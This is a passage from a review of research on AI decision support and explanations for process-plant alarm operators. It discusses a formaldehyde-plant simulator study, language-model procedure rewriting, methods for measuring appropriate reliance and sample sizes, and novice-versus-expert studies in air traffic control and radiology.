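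During an alarm flood, the display might show only the action and how to tell if it worked, and operators could click to see the rest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a "What If" display that shows the likely consequences of following the advice. Their influence diagram already makes the necessary predictions, but they did not test this display.

### Ninety-two people in a simulated control room

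Several papers from 2024 and 2025 report on the same formaldehyde-plant experiment, so they aren't independent evidence. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. Besides the master's students mentioned earlier, the 92 participants included some doctoral candidates, professors and outsiders. Most had little practical experience, so they count as novices here.

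Each participant watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then handled the three scenarios, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each. The plant had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones, and the last scenario produced an alarm flood. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23:

| Group | Alarm priorities | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
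| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | Screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | Screen | Yes |

Each group differs from the previous one in a single feature, so comparing groups 2 and 3 measures the effect of moving the procedures from paper to screen, and comparing groups 3 and 4 measures the effect of adding the AI.

#### Paper or screen

The format of the procedures made little difference. In 2025, Amazu and colleagues analyzed 87 participants, comparing groups 2 and 3 on 31 measures across the three scenarios. They found three significant differences, when one or two would be likely by chance alone. With on-screen procedures, people adjusted the nitrogen valve sooner in the first scenario, had fewer poor results but also fewer of the very best in the second, and acknowledged fewer alarms in the third.

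Amazu, McGrory and colleagues (2024), in *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, tested how well the same two groups understood the situation by asking which alarm to check first, why it had sounded and what their actions would change. The paper group usually scored slightly higher, which the researchers see as a clear pattern, but none of the nine differences was statistically significant.

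The experiment also didn't test a good on-screen procedure. The screen showed the same text as the paper version, and participants had to find it through a menu because the alarm did not link to its procedure. A link would remove this search, which could help a novice who doesn't yet know the plant's sections and codes.

#### What the AI added

Adding the AI made people much faster in the first two scenarios. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured the time from the fault to the first switch from automatic to manual control:

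| Scenario | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: failed pressure controller | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| 2: failed nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 3: cooling fault with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (difference not significant) |

The 2025 analysis found that the AI group also recovered the tank pressure faster in the first two scenarios and set off fewer alarms. The group's "overall performance" was better too, but in these scenarios that measure ranks people by recovery time, so it mostly repeats the speed result. The consequences for the plant improved significantly only in the second scenario. Error rates did not differ significantly in any scenario.

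In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did no better on any other measure. Amazu and colleagues define response time for this scenario as survival time, or how long the participant kept the reactor under control, so a longer time is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a shorter average with the AI (680 seconds) than without it (788 seconds), although that difference could be due to chance.

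A much simpler aid, colouring alarms by priority, may have helped more during the flood. Group 2, which had different colours for low, medium and high priority, made significantly fewer errors in the third scenario than group 1, whose alarms were all white. This was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. But a plant that has not yet set its alarm priorities should probably do that before buying an AI adviser.

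The comparison covers the AI support as a whole, so any part of it could have made people faster: the named fault, its possible consequences, the shortened list of steps or the exact setting. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the advice could also appear before the alarm, so some of the gain may have come from starting earlier rather than from better guidance.

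*Quantifying the effectiveness of an alarm management system through human factors studies* (Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, 2014) tested a display that predicted when critical alarms would occur. People using it reached a diagnosis sooner, but they did not identify the root cause more accurately. Extra time is valuable when a reactor is warming up, but a novice given only an earlier warning can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

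#### Faster, but less aware

The AI's speed came with lower awareness of the situation on one of the two measures Mietkiewicz and colleagues used. When researchers questioned participants during the task, the group with AI scored significantly lower than the group without it. When participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, the groups did not differ significantly.

Part of this gap may come from differences in the questions. People without AI had to say which alarm to check first and why it had sounded, while people with AI had to say what the system's suggestion was about and whether it was clear, so the scores for these questions are hard to compare. But both groups had to say, in the last question, what their action would change. The AI group also scored significantly lower on the corresponding measure, which is better evidence that some people carried out steps without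 understanding their effects.

The shortened instructions could explain this. The ordinary procedures had troubleshooting, control and evaluation phases, while the AI's version kept only the actions needed at that moment. This saves time, but it omits the phases in which a novice would check the cause and find out whether the action had worked. The experiment did not test this explanation. Testing it would require comparing short instructions with and without those phases.

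In *Analyzing Operator States*, people who found the AI easier to understand also tended to show greater awareness. This is only a correlation, and people who understood the plant better may have found the AI's advice clearer. The experiment lacked the advice-only condition needed to settle whether understanding the AI improved awareness.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the AI reduced workload, but the evidence for this is weak. The groups did not differ significantly in their total score on a standard workload questionnaire, or in mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI, and that doesn't show that people had more attention to spare for other alarms.

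### Where the guidance broke down

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes participants who lacked parts of the guidance and did not know what their actions would lead to. They often thought their efforts were having no effect, so they abandoned the recommended steps and tried others, some of them wrong.

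Some procedures also told people to take an action but not how long to wait for its effect, and participants felt tempted to intervene again immediately. A novice who starts the standby pump could feel the same temptation, because the reactor may stay warm for several minutes even though the pump is working. An unnecessary second action could upset a process that was already recovering.

Participants also complained that they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. The researchers added a message at the end of the task, which people found helpful, and they suggest similar feedback after each key action. The feedback should report the state of the process, not just that someone has pressed a button. For example, "Standby pump running, flow back to 99" gives a novice more information than "step complete".

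The AI's suggestions could also interfere with the ordinary procedures. Some participants followed both at once and thought the two conflicted, so they often stopped using the AI. Others used the AI only when they had too little time for the full procedure. If the AI omits or reorders steps, the display should therefore show which parts of the approved procedure its advice replaces and why.

During the alarm flood in the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did. Guidance for a flood may need to specify which alarms can safely wait, because a novice who sees twenty unanswered alarms has no other way to know this.

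### Turning procedures into instructions with a language model

A language model can rewrite a diagnosis or a long procedure as a few steps for the present situation. Typically, the software finds the procedure for the alarm and gives it to the model along with the diagnosis and the current readings, and the model writes the instructions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation because the model works from retrieved documents as well as from patterns learned in training.

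The pump procedure might cover blocked strainers, closed valves and faulty transmitters on three pages. The model could select the part on strainers, replace equipment codes with plain names and insert the current pressure drop. A novice could then ask why the reactor can keep running and get an answer based on the same documents.

The instructions can draw on four kinds of information: the approved procedure, live readings, a list of available equipment, and a model of causes and consequences, such as an influence diagram. Each prevents a different mistake. The equipment list can show that a standby pump named in the procedure's permitted steps is out for repair. Live readings show the plant's present state, but predicting the effect of an action requires the model.

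Grounding reduces errors but doesn't rule them out, because the software may retrieve the wrong procedure. In the formaldehyde experiment, operators twice followed the procedure for high pressure (alarm PAH01) when the alarm was for low pressure (PAL01), a mistake that could lower the pressure further. A search that ranks documents by similarity could make the same mistake, because the two procedures share most of their wording. Looking up the procedure by its exact alarm code is safer.

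The model may also leave out a step or a waiting time when it shortens the text, or give a number that is not in its sources. Ordinary software can catch many of these errors. It can check that each piece of equipment exists, that required steps are present and in order, and that every setting is within its permitted range, as the formaldehyde system did with its exact values. Instructions can also go out of date while the operator is reading them, so the software should repeat these checks when the readings change.

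Errors in the reasons are harder to catch. A language model can give a convincing reason for starting the standby pump even if nothing compared that action with the alternatives. One remedy is to let an influence diagram choose the action and use the language model only to put the result into words. The novice would still read that switching pumps is cheap and waiting is dangerous, but those claims would come from the calculation, and an engineer could check the numbers.

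The formaldehyde experiments can't show whether such instructions would help, because their recommendations came from influence diagrams, not a language model. Asking people whether the text is clear wouldn't show this either. A trial would have to record whether novices start the right pump, how long they take, and whether they stop when the readings contradict the instructions.

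## How can one tell whether explanations improve outcomes?

Researchers can evaluate an explanation of a pump alarm, such as a chart of sensor contributions, by measuring whether it is faithful to the model, whether operators understand it, whether they like it, or whether they act better with it. Only better action protects the reactor, but it is the hardest of the four to measure, so researchers often measure something easier and assume that better action will follow.

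An explanation can be faithful, easy to understand or well liked without improving outcomes. A faithful chart doesn't help an operator who would have started the standby pump anyway, or one who doesn't know the pump exists. An operator may understand the chart, take its clarity as a sign that the model is right, and act on a false alarm. Another may like the display because it is tidy.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. To test whether the flow reading drove the score, a researcher might replace the reading with a normal value and see how far the score falls. The result depends on which normal value the researcher chooses, as with Shapley values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers must justify such choices by the explanation's purpose and the rules that apply to it, and uses the notice a bank sends when it refuses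 credit as its worked example. An alarm explanation is meant to help an operator decide whether something is wrong now, which favours using the usual flow at today's load as the normal value instead of a yearly average.

### From computed scores to real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and how realistic the task is:

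| Level | People and task | Example for the pump alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a computed score stands in for quality | Count the sensors in each explanation and prefer the shorter list |
| Human-grounded | People, often without special training, do a simplified task | Students see two charts and choose the clearer one |
| Application-grounded | Domain experts do the real task or part of it | Operators handle pump alarms in a plant simulator |

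Computed scores are easy to obtain, but researchers still have to show that better scores lead to better outcomes. A list of three sensors is shorter than a list of ten, but it helps only if it includes the sensors the operator needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such scores mainly for types of explanation that have already been tested with people, or for methods too immature to test that way.

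Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people can understand under severe time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention plant operation as a setting where people must understand explanations quickly. A laboratory test with a ten-second limit could rule out displays that take too long to understand during an alarm flood, before any operator spends time on them. It could not show that the remaining displays help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on stand-in tasks and opinions to show that.

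Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people in tests with domain experts. An experienced operator could write a short note for each pump alarm. If novices did better with the notes than with the attributions, the attributions would lack something novices can use. If neither helped, the obstacle might be something else, such as too little time to read.

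### Predicting what the model will do

The usual test of understanding is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output from the input and an explanation. For the pump, participants would see the readings and the attribution but not the score, and say whether the model raised an alarm. The correct answer is whatever the model did, even if it was wrong.

A related test is counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it as seeing the original input, output and explanation, then predicting how the model would behave if the input changed. An operator might have to predict whether the alarm would still have sounded if the motor current had been normal.

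An explanation can reveal the model's answer. If alarms always come with long-barred charts, people can predict alarms from the bars without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this in their forward test by showing explanations only while people were learning how the model behaved, then testing them on new cases without explanations. They measured how much people's accuracy changed from before they saw the explanations to after. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), none of the five methods clearly helped for a model that classified text.

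An operator who has learned that the model raises an alarm whenever the flow reading drops can score perfectly on forward simulation without knowing whether any given alarm is real. That is the main question an operator has to answer. Forward simulation is more useful when it includes cases the model gets wrong, because an operator who can predict these mistakes knows when to look for other evidence.

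### Fourteen operators and a hidden forecast

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried forward simulation with the 14 control-room operators at the Swedish copper mine and paper company. Their paper, *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, describes three measures used in the same sessions. They held the sessions outside the control room because an experiment there could have interfered with the process.

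The evaluation began with *subjective comparison*. Operators explored the dashboard one explanation at a time, said aloud what they saw, and then compared the explanations. Because nobody had told them what each display meant, the exercise exposed their misunderstandings of the sensor-importance matrix. It also showed that another display, of the sensors and times the model had weighted most heavily, largely repeated the matrix.

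To test *forward simulation*, the researchers covered the model's forecast with a sheet of paper. The operators pointed to where they thought the hidden line went and estimated the rise or fall. Only four used the explanations to do this, and those four had also shown a better grasp of them earlier. The others made their own forecasts from the sensors they normally watch. Brorsson and colleagues report the four as two of seven operators at the paper mill and two of six at the mine, but they list six and eight participants, so the exact shares are uncertain.

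Experienced operators are hard to test this way because a good operator and a good model both predict the process well. Their forecasts will often agree even if the operator has no idea how the model works. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. In the pump case, an operator who correctly says that the model raised no alarm during a real blockage must know something about the model as well as the pump.

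The researchers measured *subjective satisfaction* with interviews and a questionnaire that used a five-point scale. The interviews were most useful for explaining what the researchers had already observed. All eight operators at the mine struggled to find the right information during forward simulation. The researchers needed several follow-up questions to learn that the display lacked sensors the operators normally take into account, which a low rating alone would not have revealed.

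The sessions were a good way to find faults in a prototype, but they can't show whether the explanations would improve operation. The operators predicted a forecast rather than choosing an action, and nobody used the forecast without explanations. They also saw all the explanations at once, so it is hard to tell which were useful.

### What ratings cannot settle

Ratings of explanations are easy to collect, but readers can easily overinterpret them. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts in machine learning tried three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, in no-code software for building models. They then rated the explanations on eight qualities, such as usefulness, completeness and trust. The novices gave somewhat higher ratings (p = 0.082), while the experts were more critical of the amount of detail.

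The p-value means that if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 8% of such studies. That misses the usual 5% threshold, and with only ten people in each group, the result doesn't settle whether the groups differ. The researchers also split the average scores into "high" and "low" at the median, so a score just above the median counted the same as a perfect one. This discards information, which is a particular problem in a small study.

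A larger study, with hundreds of participants, could have established whether novices give higher ratings, but not why. Novices may give higher ratings because they learn more from the explanations or because they are less able to see what is missing. In the pump case, a high rating from a novice could mean that the chart helped, or that the novice didn't notice it had left out the strainer.

Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in using the model. But every participant saw explanations, so the ratings can't show an improvement over having none. The study defined expertise by knowledge of machine learning, not of industrial processes. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, likewise divide users into AI novices, data experts and AI experts.

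People can even be satisfied with explanations that have no useful content, which researchers call placebic explanations. For the pump, one might read "The alarm sounded because the readings were abnormal." In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people given explanations they could act on scored significantly higher on puzzles than people given placebic ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a closely related experiment, had the same result. It also found that people's ratings depended more on how well they had done than on which explanations they had received. An operator might similarly rate a display highly after a good shift, even if the display had not helped.

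People's reports of their own reliance are only a rough guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in following the advice. How often people follow advice also does not show whether they follow it only when it is right.

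### A design that isolates the explanation

A sound experiment would compare three conditions: the plant's ordinary alarms and screens without AI, AI advice alone, and AI advice with an explanation. Each condition would have one group of novices and one of experts, making six groups in total.

The invented results below show why all six matter.

| Share of correct actions | No AI | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Gain from the explanation |
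|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Experts | 70% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Most of the novices' improvement and all of the experts' came from the advice. Without the advice-only groups, the explanation would seem to have helped novices by 30 points and experts by five. The last column shows the effect of the explanation itself, which is ten points larger for novices than for experts.

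Researchers can randomly assign people to the three conditions, but not to a level of expertise. Experts may also be older, work different shifts or have had different training, and any of these might explain why their gains differ from those of novices. Recording each person's years at the console and testing their process knowledge would at least show which kind of expertise correlates with the gain.

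Few experiments resemble this design. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 tested lay people, and almost half used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise.

#### How often the AI should be wrong

The experiment has to include wrong advice, because an explanation that makes people more willing to follow the AI looks beneficial if the AI is always right. It also has to include wrong explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes work that treats the two separately, since correct advice can come with an incorrect explanation and the other way round. For 20 alarms, the mixture might be:

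| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 12 alarms | 2 alarms |
| Wrong advice | 3 alarms | 3 alarms |

The advice would then be wrong 30% of the time and the explanation 25% of the time. A correct explanation of wrong advice might show that the model relied on a faulty transmitter. A wrong explanation might attribute the score to the motor current when it was due to the flow reading.

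Researchers should report how often the advice is wrong, because the overall result depends on it. Suppose an explanation raises operators' accuracy from 90% to 95% when the advice is right, but lowers it from 60% to 50% when the advice is wrong. If 10% of the advice is wrong, the explanation raises overall accuracy from 87% to 90.5%. If half of the advice is wrong, it lowers overall accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. The explanation has no net effect on accuracy when one-third of the advice is wrong.

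Researchers can include more AI errors in a study than a real plant would produce, which gives participants more chances to catch them, and then adjust the result to the plant's own error rate. This adjustment is approximate, because people who see many errors may become more cautious. Where possible, the errors should come from the real model. Seven of the 22 reviewed studies simulated the AI, which makes error rates easy to control, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

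### What to count

A study of alarms could record five outcomes:

| Outcome | In the pump case | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | The operator starts the standby pump for a blocked strainer, or calls a technician for a faulty transmitter | Engineers agree on the right actions before the study begins |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the start of the blockage until the flow and reactor temperature are back to normal | Include people who never get there |
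| Missed faults | The strainer is blocked and the operator takes no effective action | Include enough real faults |
| Needless interventions | The operator shuts down the reactor when only the transmitter has failed | Record the cost of each one |
| Later unaided performance | Weeks later, the operator handles new faults without AI | Compare with people who never had explanations |

The time operators take to reach a safe state should be measured from the start of the fault. An AI alarm may sound earlier than a fixed-limit alarm, and timing operators from their own alarm would hide that advantage. Excluding operators who never reach a safe state would make a group with many failures look fast.

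Evaluations should count missed faults and needless interventions separately because an explanation can reduce one while increasing the other. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues point out that following wrong advice and overriding correct advice affect decision quality differently.

Testing operators later without the AI shows whether they have retained anything they learned. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) found a relationship between learning and appropriate reliance in an experiment with 100 participants, but this doesn't show that operators would retain what they learned for a month.

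Researchers should choose one main outcome before they see any results, because a study with many measures, like the formaldehyde experiment, is likely to show some differences by chance.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The share of correct final decisions doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. An operator who already believed that the strainer was blocked may agree with the AI without relying on it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to decide once before the advice and again after it. They then use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

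relative AI reliance = (times a person switched from a wrong decision to the AI's correct advice) / (times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (times a person kept a correct decision despite wrong advice) / (times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Suppose an operator judges whether each of 40 alarms is true or false, and keeps the original answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

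| First decision | AI advice | Alarms | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 6/10, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 6/8, or 75%. The operator was right in 28 of 40 cases (70%) before the advice and 32 (80%) after it, while the AI alone was right in 75%. The result therefore meets the criterion of Schemmer and colleagues, who reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results better than both the operator alone and the AI alone.

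Both measures matter because an operator can maximise either one with a simple habit. An operator who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues applied the measures in an online experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw which words had influenced the model. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% with advice alone and 38.9% with explanations, a difference at the usual threshold for significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, so the improvement could not have been detected from a trust questionnaire alone.

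Other explanations have improved one measure but worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations based on examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that showed the importance of each input, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. More recently, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

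A simulator could record an operator's first decision about an alarm by showing the ordinary alarm and readings, and revealing the AI's advice only after the operator has decided. But the pause gives operators thinking time that a real alarm may not allow, and committing to an answer may make them more reluctant to change it. Comparing them with a second group that receives the advice immediately would show whether the extra step had altered the result.

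### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose the explanation is expected to raise the share of correct actions from 70% to 80%. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Here,

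n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The study needs about 290 decisions with advice only and another 290 with explanations, or 580 in total.

Testing whether novices gain *more* than experts takes far more. In the invented results, novices gained ten points and experts none. To estimate the difference between those gains, researchers have to combine four percentages, each with its own random error. The sum in the formula then has four terms:

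n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.19 + 0.19) / 0.01 ≈ 590.

Each of the four groups needs about 590 decisions, for a total of roughly 2,350, about four times as many as before. Two more groups of the same size without AI would bring the total to about 3,500. If the true difference between the gains were five points instead of ten, all these numbers would roughly quadruple.

A ten-point gain from explanations may be optimistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the gains were only 2.1 and 3.8 points, and detecting the smaller one would take about 8,300 independent decisions in each condition. A small study that finds "no significant effect" may therefore have had little chance of detecting a gain of this size.

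#### Why 20 decisions by one operator are not 20 independent decisions

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. An operator who never thinks to suspect the transmitter will probably get every transmitter fault wrong. From twenty such errors, researchers would learn about one operator's habit but little about other operators.

Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. If each operator makes *m* decisions, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many decisions in total. With a ρ of 0.1, the numbers are:

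| Decisions per operator | Equivalent independent decisions | Operators per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 290 |
| 5 | 3.6 | about 81 |
| 20 | 6.9 | about 42 |
| 100 | 9.2 | about 32 |

Each operator counts as at most ten independent decisions, no matter how many alarms they handle, so the study needs at least 29 operators in each condition. That is hard to achieve when a unit like the one at Boxberg has four or five operators on duty, so researchers may have to recruit from several plants.

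The alarms in a study are a sample, just as the operators are, so if every operator sees the same three wrong pieces of advice, the result may depend on particular features of those three. Hase and Bansal repeatedly drew random samples of both their participants and their test items to see how much the result varied.

Explanations can be tested by comparing separate groups of operators, one given explanations and one given only advice. If each operator instead worked under both conditions, someone who learned from an explanation that the motor current should follow the flow would still know this when the explanation was gone, which would make advice alone look better than it is. Separate groups are also the only way to measure later unaided performance fairly. However, they require more people, because operators no longer serve as their own comparison.

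### Simulator or plant?

A simulator is the natural place to test the full design because researchers can block the strainer at a chosen moment and repeat the same fault for every operator. They also know for certain which alarms are true, and they can give wrong advice without endangering anyone.

The main weakness of a simulator study is that participants know they are being tested. They expect something to go wrong within the hour, whereas an operator on a night shift may have seen only false alarms for a week. An explanation that works for alert participants in a simulator may go unread in the plant. Long sessions with ordinary work and many false alarms would narrow this gap but would take a lot of operators' time.

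A plant trial shows what people do in their normal work. At first, only the researchers might see the model's alarms and explanations. This stage shows how often the advice and explanations are wrong, but not how operators respond. In the next stage, operators could see the advice all the time and the explanations only in randomly chosen weeks. Switching by week is more practical than switching by alarm, because colleagues talk to each other and a display that keeps changing may confuse them. However, decisions by the same crew in the same week are not independent, so the trial needs many weeks.

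In a plant, nobody knows for certain which alarms were true. Technicians are likely to inspect a pump after an alarm the operator accepted, but not after one the operator dismissed. Missed faults then never enter the record, and an explanation that persuades operators to dismiss real alarms could seem to reduce false ones. One remedy is to inspect a random sample of the dismissed alarms. If operators dismiss 100 alarms, and technicians inspect 20 of them and find one real fault, the best estimate is that operators missed about five faults, although the true number could be quite different. Researchers also can't deliberately give wrong advice in a working plant, so they have to wait for the model to make its own mistakes.

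### Studying faults that almost never happen

The most dangerous faults are too rare for an ordinary plant trial. A plant with 20 blocked strainers a year would take 29 years to collect the 580 decisions needed to detect a rise from 70% to 80%. No single plant could collect enough decisions about a fault that happens once a decade.

Simulators can supply the missing cases, as long as the rare fault comes as a surprise. If operators know that a session is about a loss of cooling, it will show only how well they respond to a fault they expect. Hiding one serious fault among many routine alarms would be better, although the same fault will surprise each operator only once. Plants that already hold regular simulator training could add a case to each session and pool the results over several years and sites.

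Researchers can also replay past incidents. They feed the recorded sensor data to the model, stop just before the original operators acted, and ask participating operators what they would do. The fault and the data are real, but the recording can't show the effects of a different decision. If a participant starts the standby pump earlier than the original operator did, researchers need a simulation to find out whether the reactor would have stayed cool.

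When faults are rare, a test may include too few to rule out a substantial miss rate, even if operators catch them all. If operators miss none of *n* independent test faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 60 faults without a miss, they might still be missing one in 20. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 faults without a miss.

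## Who gains more from explanations, novices or experts?

Less experienced people often gain more from AI advice, such as a message that the pump is probably losing cooling water, though not in every study. None of the studies below reliably shows that either group gains more from having that advice explained. The claim that novices gain more from explainable AI combines the benefit of the advice with the benefit of the explanation, and only studies that also test advice without an explanation can separate the two.

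### Who gains more from advice

The best-known evidence on advice comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's field study of 5,179 customer-support agents, who used a generative AI assistant that recommended what to tell customers. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the assistant raised productivity, mainly among newer and less-skilled agents, but did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced. With the AI, weaker agents began to write more like strong ones, so the assistant may have been passing on what the best agents already knew.

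The study doesn't show whether explanations would have helped anyone. An agent can also judge a suggested reply by reading it, but an operator can't tell from the words "start the standby pump" whether the strainer is blocked.

Advice can even hinder experts. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, AI improved how agents interacted with customers but did not help them resolve more customer problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers.

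Experts don't always gain less. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten patients. They answered first without AI and then with a model's predictions and SHAP attributions. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases the doctors identified, rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. The doctors saw the predictions and attributions together, so their effects can't be separated. Some of the gain may also have come from looking at each patient a second time.

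### Air traffic controllers with and without a heatmap

Air traffic control resembles alarm response, because controllers monitor traffic and intervene when two aircraft may come too close. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 experts with 10 students at France's civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts had 15 years of operational experience on average, and most were now instructors. The students had nearly finished their training, so they were novices mainly in practical experience.

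To resolve each conflict, an algorithm generated many sets of flight paths, favoured those with short conflicts, short routes and few changes of direction, and repeatedly altered and combined them. In the advice-only condition, controllers saw the best solution and the sequence of instructions to give. In the other condition, they also saw a heatmap of the paths the algorithm had explored. Green marked areas where aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart, and red marked areas where they would come closer than that. If the AI suggested a right turn, the controller could see whether a left turn would also have been safe.

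Everyone worked under both conditions, with a warm-up scenario and a measured scenario in each. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, from which the researchers calculated

workload = (theta power at the front of the head) / (alpha power further back).

Theta and alpha are brain rhythms, and theta tends to rise and alpha to fall with mental effort. A second index compared alpha on the right and left of the forehead. Some researchers take this comparison as a sign of whether a person feels drawn to something or put off by it. Questionnaires covered willingness to use the system and its perceived impact on work.

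| Measure | Effect of the heatmap | Students compared with experts, overall | Did the heatmap's effect differ between the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference (p = 0.454) | Not significantly (p = 0.939) |
| Willingness to use the system | Higher (p = 0.048) | Students higher (p = 0.002) | Not significantly (p = 0.427) |
| Perceived impact on work | None detected (p = 0.620) | Students higher (p < 0.001) | Not significantly (p = 0.568) |
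| Acceptance, from brain activity | Not significant (p = 0.070) | Not significant (p = 0.094) | Not significantly (p = 0.421) |

The students expected the AI to have a larger impact on their work whether or not it came with a heatmap, so this result is about the advice rather than the heatmap. Only the last column compares how much each group gained from the explanation. It shows no significant difference, but a sample of 21 people is too small to rule one out. With groups this small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's average gain exceeds the other's by about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be very large.

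The two positive results are also fragile. With four outcomes, a common correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, and neither result meets that threshold.

The researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone resolved a conflict, so the experiment does not show whether the heatmap affected task performance. The lower workload is a benefit if the heatmap made the solution easier to check, but workload could also fall because people accepted the solution without checking it.

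The two groups differed more in interviews than in their questionnaires. The students generally preferred the heatmap, while the experts ultimately favoured the advice alone and warned that the heatmap could clutter the display and hide critical information. Participants also saw more use for the heatmap in training and planning than in live traffic. These comments fit the expertise reversal effect, in which extra instruction hinders people who already know the material, but they are opinions about the display and don't show whether it made control better or worse.

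### Doctors with and without specialist training

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) did measure decisions. Its participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often review chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. The radiologists averaged 9.5 years of professional experience and the other physicians 10.8, so the groups differed in specialist knowledge rather than time on the job. The non-radiologists are much like the technician who has replaced hundreds of bearings without learning how to calculate their fault frequency.

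Each physician diagnosed eight X-rays using written findings and a proposed diagnosis. On half of the images, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers analysed six of the cases, because one showed a healthy chest with nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). These results don't show that explanations help only non-specialists, even though only the first gain is significant. The two gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the main statistical model did not test that difference. A rough calculation from the two p-values gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −5 to +9 points, so the radiologists may even have gained more.

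The accuracy scores should also be interpreted carefully, because the advice was always correct and a diagnosis counted as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. A physician who accepted every suggestion without opening an image would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see that the advice was right, or only made it more persuasive. About half of the participants read that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from a radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it.

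#### Residents and specialists reading ECGs

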